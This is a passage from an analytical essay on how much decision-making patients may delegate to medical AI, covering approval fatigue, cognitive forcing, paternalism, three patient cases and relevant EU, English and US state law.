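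If the woman with diabetes had to approve every meal plan, she would reach 50 approvals in 17 days, and by then she might be approving them as automatically as the testers did. She might also turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed approvals or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands.

People seem to think harder about larger questions that come up less often. When the coding agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. The comparison with routine commands is rough, since people can reasonably disagree with a plan more often than with a command. But a reconsideration prompt is more like a plan than a command, so there is reason to expect patients to pay it more attention, as long as it stays rare.

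People also change their own settings over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who had used the coding agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users had stopped checking each step but were still watching, and stepped in when something went wrong.

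The first half of this pattern could well apply to patients, but the second half is much less likely to. If a patient's AI gives her months of good advice, she will probably let it do more over time, and she will tend to say yes when asked whether she is happy with that. A programmer can see that a test has failed and stop the agent, but a patient whose tablet dose is slightly wrong may see no sign of it. She could therefore give the AI as much freedom as an experienced programmer does without learning to catch its mistakes.

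These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so some of the difference may arise because people who lost trust after a bad error left before reaching 750 sessions. Part of the rise may also come from users adjusting a product that asks for approval by default. The data therefore provide little information about patients who abandon an AI too early, for whom a prompt might be just as useful.

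### Making people think before they accept advice

A patient may open a reconsideration prompt but agree without thinking. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by interrupting quick, habitual judgement and making people reason before they see or accept an answer. The method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. In medicine, a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" can make a doctor consider another explanation before settling on a diagnosis. With AI, the software can ask for the person's own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or show it only on request.

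*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment on AI advice by Buçinca and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. However, people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also increase mental effort and make people do worse at the task.

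Later work supports the idea, but the unfinished advice in Bo and colleagues' jar task raised under-reliance while cutting over-reliance. Training seems to be no substitute for interrupting people as they decide. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research in which people taught AI literacy still showed some automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions uncritically, when they made diagnoses with a language model's help.

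Cognitive forcing works on a single piece of advice, so it fits L1 and L2. At L3 the patient may never see the advice, and the prompt about her setting may be the system's only opportunity to make her think. The system could ask which level she would choose today before reminding her which one she chose in week 26, or ask her to guess how many of the 105 meals led to a high reading before showing the answer. If she guesses none and the answer is 12, she learns something about her own judgement as well as the AI's. Nobody seems to have tried this with patients.

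The prompt should probably also ask about something specific. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) tested different kinds of reflection on students practising therapy skills with AI feedback. Students engaged nine times as much when they reflected on one thing they had said alongside the AI's suggested alternative as when they reflected on the whole session. They often combined the two versions instead of adopting the AI's. For the woman with diabetes, that would mean showing her one misjudged breakfast next to a better one, as well as the five-week totals.

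The trial can't show whether the specific example or the comparison made one exercise more popular, because that exercise had both. It also measured engagement, not over-reliance, and its participants were students who had come to learn. A woman in her eighth month of pregnancy who wants help planning breakfast may have less patience for exercises than they did.

The most serious problem with cognitive forcing as a safeguard for vulnerable users is that it may help them least. In the 2021 experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from it, on average, than people who don't. That enjoyment is a lasting trait, and a tired or frightened patient may not behave like someone who lacks it. But if the benefit depends on a willingness to make an effort, a patient who delegated because she had no energy left is likely to gain least. She still faces all the delay and irritation, and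 may turn the prompts off in response.

A harder question on the screen is probably the wrong remedy for her. With her permission, the AI could instead send a record of the 105 meals it has planned to the diabetes nurse, who could go through it with her at the next appointment and ask who should plan her meals from now on. The review would take a few minutes of the nurse's time and give the patient a second opinion on the AI's work from someone who can recognise a dangerous meal plan.

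## Protecting patients while respecting their choice

The woman with gestational diabetes may not want the nurse to review her meal plans with her. She left her meals to the AI so that she could stop thinking about food, and discussing who should plan them makes her think about it again. If she is competent and knows that the AI makes mistakes, a safeguard that returns the decision to her takes away what she wanted from the AI.

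Let *r* be the distress she avoids by delegating a decision, *e* the extra chance of a serious mistake when the AI decides instead of her, and *h* the harm such a mistake does. Delegating leaves her better off when

*r* > *e* × *h*.

Suppose an evening of worry counts as 1 unit of harm, and the AI raises the chance of a serious mistake by one percentage point. If a badly planned meal does 5 units of harm, delegating meal planning is worthwhile even if it spares her only a few minutes of worry. If a badly chosen delivery date does 1,000 units of harm, delegating that choice would have to spare her ten evenings of worry. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than she does, *e* is negative and she gains by delegating even if she doesn't mind deciding.

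The provider can measure error rates, so it usually knows more about *e* than the patient does. Only she can judge how large *r* is, and her judgment also matters a lot in estimating *h*, because people fear different outcomes. A safeguard can help her decide by giving her a better estimate of *e*, but it makes the decision for her if it disregards *r* on the theory that patients ought to take part in their care.

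Some of this conflict is avoidable, because the woman wants somebody else to plan her meals and it doesn't have to be the AI. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how medicine moved from "doctor knows best" towards decisions that doctors and patients share. It also cites work on "benevolent coaching", in which patients seek more directive guidance from a compassionate doctor. A nurse who offers to take over the meal plans would spare the woman almost as much distress as the AI does. A referral should therefore make clear whether the clinician is willing to decide or will hand the decision back to the patient.

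### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Soft paternalism interferes only to make sure the choice is informed and voluntary, and then respects it. Hard paternalism overrides even an informed and voluntary choice. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him, while a hard paternalist stops him.

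Making a patient wait one day before moving from AI autonomy level L2 to L3 is soft paternalism, provided that the level changes after the wait. Refusing L3 to a patient who still wants it after reading the error rates and thinking it over overnight is hard paternalism.

The difference disappears if a designer treats the choice itself as proof of incompetence, for example by assuming that any woman who leaves her delivery date to an AI must have misunderstood the risks. A soft safeguard needs a test that someone who wants L3 can pass, such as explaining in her own words what the AI will decide and what could go wrong.

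### What makes a choice the patient's own

Philosophers disagree about what patient autonomy requires, and their accounts favour different safeguards. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) distinguish competence from authenticity in *Autonomy by Design*.

Competence consists of the abilities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, planning and self-control. It includes knowing when to stop and question a tool, which is hard with AI because it rarely shows signs of failing. With an MRI scanner, by contrast, a radiologist can see that the patient isn't holding his breath and pause the scan. So even a patient with excellent judgement may be unable to supervise an AI's advice about insulin. She may also lose skills by relying on the AI, or never acquire them. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which students gave good feedback on each other's work with an AI's help, but did significantly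 worse once they no longer had it. This account supports warning patients when the AI is likely to fail and having them practise some decisions without it.

A choice is authentic only if the values behind it are the person's own. The Delft interviewee who wanted to do as little as possible might always have felt that way. But if an app had praised her every time she left a decision alone, it might have partly shaped her preference. A clinician could ask whether she felt the same before she used the AI, and whether she would still want to delegate if she knew how the app had encouraged her to.

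A third account of autonomy starts from relationships, which can support or undermine it. A midwife who takes time to listen may help a frightened woman find out what she wants. A husband who is tired of hearing about her diet may push her towards L3, even though she understands the AI well and passes every test of competence. A private conversation with the midwife might fix this problem, but a settings screen can't.

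### Delegating as an exercise of autonomy

On any of these accounts, a patient can exercise her autonomy by delegating a decision. Buijsman and colleagues accept that people often give up autonomy in one task to pursue larger goals, as when a programmer forgets how to write some code unaided but produces better software with AI. They are more worried when people give up judgement and control over their values. Counting carbohydrates is close to mental arithmetic, so a patient loses little by leaving it to a machine. A pregnant patient choosing a delivery date has to weigh the baby's risks against her own. She might reasonably delegate the calculation but keep that judgement for herself or share it with her gynaecologist.

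Some people would delegate even decisions that depend heavily on values. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 adults to train an AI agent to speak for them about resuscitation if they lost the capacity to decide. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Research cited in the paper found that human proxies get a patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases. The comparison favors the agent, because participants had just told it their preferences, and guessing between two options would be right half the time.

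Some participants saw such an agent as a way to clarify their own wishes, while others saw it as a proxy whose decisions a human would approve. Sim and colleagues also cite evidence that people may prefer AI for sensitive decisions because it acts as an "emotional buffer" and avoids the social risks of delegating to a person.

A patient could use the same idea for shorter periods. While she is well, she could choose L3 for the days after an operation and name a relative who may lower the level. But people rarely revise advance care plans, and many don't know they can, so a choice like this should have an end date.

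### From informing to blocking

A safeguard can interfere with delegation to very different degrees. The table ranks six interventions from the least to the most intrusive.

| Intervention | What it costs the patient | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A moment's attention | A risk she may not know about |
| Prompt | Time and some peace of mind | A new risk since she chose her setting |
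| Delay | Immediate relief | A step she can't reverse, or a choice made in acute distress |
| Lower the default | The AI's help, until she asks for it | Serious errors that most new users wouldn't expect |
| Require a clinician | Sole control, and often time and money | Grave or irreversible harm that she can't assess alone, or harm to others |
| Block | The option itself | Lack of capacity for this decision, or serious harm to others |

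Impaired capacity and hidden risk are grounds for soft paternalism because the patient's choice may not be informed and voluntary. Once she regains capacity or understands the risk, they no longer justify interfering. Irreversible harm is a good reason to slow down, because the mistake can't be corrected later. But it doesn't by itself justify overriding an informed patient, since patients can consent to irreversible operations.

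Limiting a patient's choice to prevent harm to others isn't paternalistic. If an AI clears a patient with uncontrolled seizures to drive at her request, she puts other road users at risk even if she understands the danger.

The order in the table can change with circumstances. A daily prompt may be more intrusive than a single block on one dangerous action. Requiring a clinician causes a short delay if a nurse answers within ten minutes, but it amounts to a block if patients can't get an appointment. Lowering the default greatly restricts patients who can't use the menu to change it, but has little effect on those who can.

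Because any detector of vulnerability wrongly flags many people, a provider should base the last two interventions mainly on the decision and its risks. Xu and colleagues also recommend matching the response to how far the danger has developed, with prevention while a vulnerability is latent and interruption when it becomes acute.

### Three patients

The first test patient is a pregnant woman who is anxious but competent and has delegated managing her calcium tablets to an AI at L3. The second is a young man in a suicidal crisis who asks a chatbot to decide whether he should stop his antidepressant. The third is an 82-year-old man with a tremor and poor eyesight, whose AI reminds him to take four long-standing medicines and records each dose.

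| | Anxious woman | Man in crisis | Older man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give the AI's error rate once | Briefly, with a helpline | Read it aloud |
| Prompt | When her treatment changes | After the crisis | At a pharmacy visit |
| Delay | One day before a higher level | Before any irreversible step, never before help | Before an unusual dose |
| Lower the default | Yes, she can change it | Yes, until he is safe | No, he may be unable to change it |
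| Require a clinician | For the delivery date | For any change to his medicine | For a new or changed medicine |
| Block | No | Dangerous actions only | No |

In the case of the anxious woman's tablets, none of the four grounds justifies more than giving her information, prompting her occasionally and adding a short delay. Anxiety is common in pregnancy and doesn't stop her from understanding what a calcium sensor does. Even if the AI makes slightly more mistakes than she would, she may still prefer to rely on it so that she can sleep well.

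Requiring a gynaecologist to agree to the delivery date is justified, though the danger to the baby is a weaker reason than it seems. English courts have ruled that a competent pregnant woman may refuse a caesarean even if the baby may die. But she can't demand that a gynaecologist deliver the baby on a date they consider unsafe. The requirement limits what the AI may arrange and leaves her right to refuse intact.

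The man in crisis is the hardest case, because the chatbot may be the only one he is willing to talk to. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles and found that crisis management was the most common safety concern. They also note that some people prefer AI to a human therapist because they fear stigma. If the system ends the conversation and gives him a phone number, he may have nobody else to talk to. Xu and colleagues argue that withdrawing a warm response can itself hurt someone in distress.

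The system should therefore keep talking to him, refuse to help him stop his medicine, and offer to connect him to a crisis service or a relative he named earlier. If his life is in immediate danger, the system is justified in calling for help without his consent, because he may be unable to weigh the decision and death would rule out any later choice. His crisis doesn't prove that he lacks the capacity to make other decisions. The restrictions should end when the crisis passes, and he and his clinician can then agree on what the AI should do next time.

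Asking the older man to approve every dose may be the worst intervention for him, even though it seems the mildest. He may find each confirmation a burden, as some of the older adults You and Zhou interviewed did. Approving every dose would respect his choice in theory but make the system useless to him. A pharmacist could instead agree a list of routine doses with him and ask the AI to call either of them, or his daughter if he wants her involved, when something falls outside the list.

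### Objections and replies

Safeguards for vulnerable people can stigmatise those they single out. Xu and colleagues argue that labelling people as vulnerable also distributes protection badly, because articulate users who fit no category get the least protection while others are restricted even when they are in no danger. Tying safeguards to the decision instead of the person avoids most of these problems. For example, everyone who asks about stopping an anti-seizure drug would see the same referral to a clinician, without anyone being labelled.

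Xu and colleagues warn, however, that uniform restrictions push people towards less regulated systems, where they face the same risks unobserved. Safeguards for all patients should therefore be mild, with stricter ones reserved for a small number of decisions.

A second objection is that prompts steer patients while seeming neutral. No prompt is entirely neutral, because the designer has to order the options and choose what to mention. But a provider can measure the effect by randomly showing patients different versions. If 20% of patients lower the AI's autonomy after one wording and 35% do after another, the wording determines the choice of at least 15% of patients. The provider should then look for wording that influences the choice less, and tell patients why it is asking. Steering a patient towards reviewing her setting is easier to defend than steering her towards a particular answer.

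Referral may also protect the company more than the patient. If she ignores the advice to see a doctor and is harmed, the company can cite that advice in court. In the starting example, the system should refer a patient when her risk exceeds 1.2%. A company that fears liability for a missed case but doesn't pay for her visit would leave *v* out of the threshold formula, which lowers its threshold to 0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.2%. It would then refer many patients whom the referral leaves worse off. Such motives are a reason to judge companies by how many patients needed care and got it, though they don't make every referral bad.

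Kim and colleagues say that patients share responsibility for how they use an AI, which critics could see as a way to shift blame. It is reasonable to expect a patient to report new symptoms and to stop using an AI she knows is faulty, but not to blame her for missing an error that most people would miss, particularly if she was ill or exhausted when she chose L3. Responsibility should depend on what each party knows and controls, so the provider should be responsible for error rates and for how well the system signals its failures. Agreeing to share responsibility should never waive a patient's right to compensation.

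Leaving patients' settings alone, as these objections might suggest, would still favour the starting level that somebody chose, because it stays in force until the patient changes it. Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* that "Abstention is not neutral" when therapists refuse to discuss their patients' chatbots, because the patients go on using them. They recommend that therapists ask about AI without judgement but let patients decide about tools they chose themselves. Some interventions are still more acceptable than others, because a default that a patient can change in two taps leaves her much freer than a block does.

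### Refusing AI altogether

A patient has a stronger claim to L0 than to L3. Patients generally have a right to refuse a treatment but no right to demand a particular one, and the same reasoning applies to AI. A competent woman is entitled to reject a highly accurate AI in decisions about her own body, even though she may be under-relying on it. If she wants the AI to set her delivery date, however, she needs a provider willing to offer this and a gynaecologist willing to act on it.

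A patient's refusal is harder to respect when the clinic has already chosen the AI. Brenner and colleagues recommend that therapists describe tools such as automatic note-takers before using them, and offer an alternative without AI "where feasible". That condition can considerably weaken the right to refuse. A therapist can take notes by hand, but a hospital may be unable to remove AI from a scanner, and a patient who can refuse only by waiting three more months doesn't have much of a choice. The clinic should at least tell her which uses she can refuse and how each refusal would affect her care.

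EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. This right could cover an AI that decides treatment alone, but probably not one that advises a doctor who actually makes the decision.

### What the law already decides

English law protects competent patients against hard paternalism. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who doubts this must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and may not treat an unwise decision as proof that she lacks capacity. She lacks capacity to make a particular decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information,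 retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice.

An AI's guess that a patient is stressed falls far short of this test, though it could prompt a clinician to assess her. The Act doesn't require any company to offer L3, so a provider can still set a low maximum level of autonomy for every patient.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the AI materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider need not have intended this. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

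The list doesn't include stress, grief or exhaustion, although they are among the most common reasons to worry about delegation. Galli and Novelli propose reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to include vulnerability that arises from interacting with AI. A neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques can also cover people outside the listed groups. Neither ban applies to an AI merely because it gives wrong advice that a patient follows.

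The bans also shouldn't prevent honest prompts to reconsider a decision. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the purpose of these rules, addresses nudges that subvert a person's free choice. It exempts lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent.

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with over-reliance directly, but it mainly protects professionals. It requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people assigned to oversee it to stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). If a hospital ran the pregnant woman's digital twin, the overseer would probably be her midwife.

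A patient who uses an AI privately at home has no such role. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a "deployer", the party responsible for using a system. This spares patients legal duties they couldn't fulfil, but it also means Article 14 doesn't give a woman at L3 any warning of her own. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues more broadly that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

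Even this protection hasn't started for most medical AI, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Many chatbots may never fall under these rules. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that software for managing depression can count as a medical device but software for general well-being doesn't, and that the line between the two is hard to draw. All chatbots must still make clear that they are AI, and the Commission's guidelines suggest repeated reminders for users in emotional distress.

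Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed on 1 August 2025, bans AI therapy by reserving therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative and supplementary tasks but not for therapeutic decisions, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight* reports. The Act's purpose clause (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*) refers to "respecting individual choice", along with access to community and faith-based support. But the ban applies even when a competent adult understands the risks and wants AI therapy.

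The strongest argument for such a ban is that someone looking for therapy can't easily judge whether a chatbot is safe. The evidence of benefit is also limited. Brenner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials in which chatbots improved depression and anxiety in the short term but had no substantial effect three months later. A narrower law could require testing and a clear warning, then let informed adults choose. The Illinois law also can't stop people from confiding in general chatbots, so it may lead some of them to use those instead of products designed for therapy.

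Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have bans similar to the one in Illinois (Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). These laws have spread even though President Trump warned states against regulating AI (Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referring them to a crisis service. In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app company, Moen (2026) counts twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states that require crisis referrals. Users can ignore the referral and keep talking to the chatbot, so these laws fit soft paternalism better than a ban does.

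SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, so a tool that only answers medical questions may fall outside it. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The count won't show whether anyone reached a crisis service, and an operator could raise it by showing a helpline to people who don't need it.

California's legislature also considered a much stricter bill in 2026. SB 903 would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment (So (2026), in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra (2026), in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*). California was not on Ruder's list of states with bans in November. Under a rule like this, patients could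 no longer decline the clinician and keep the AI's advice, so those without access to a clinician would lose the AI's advice too.
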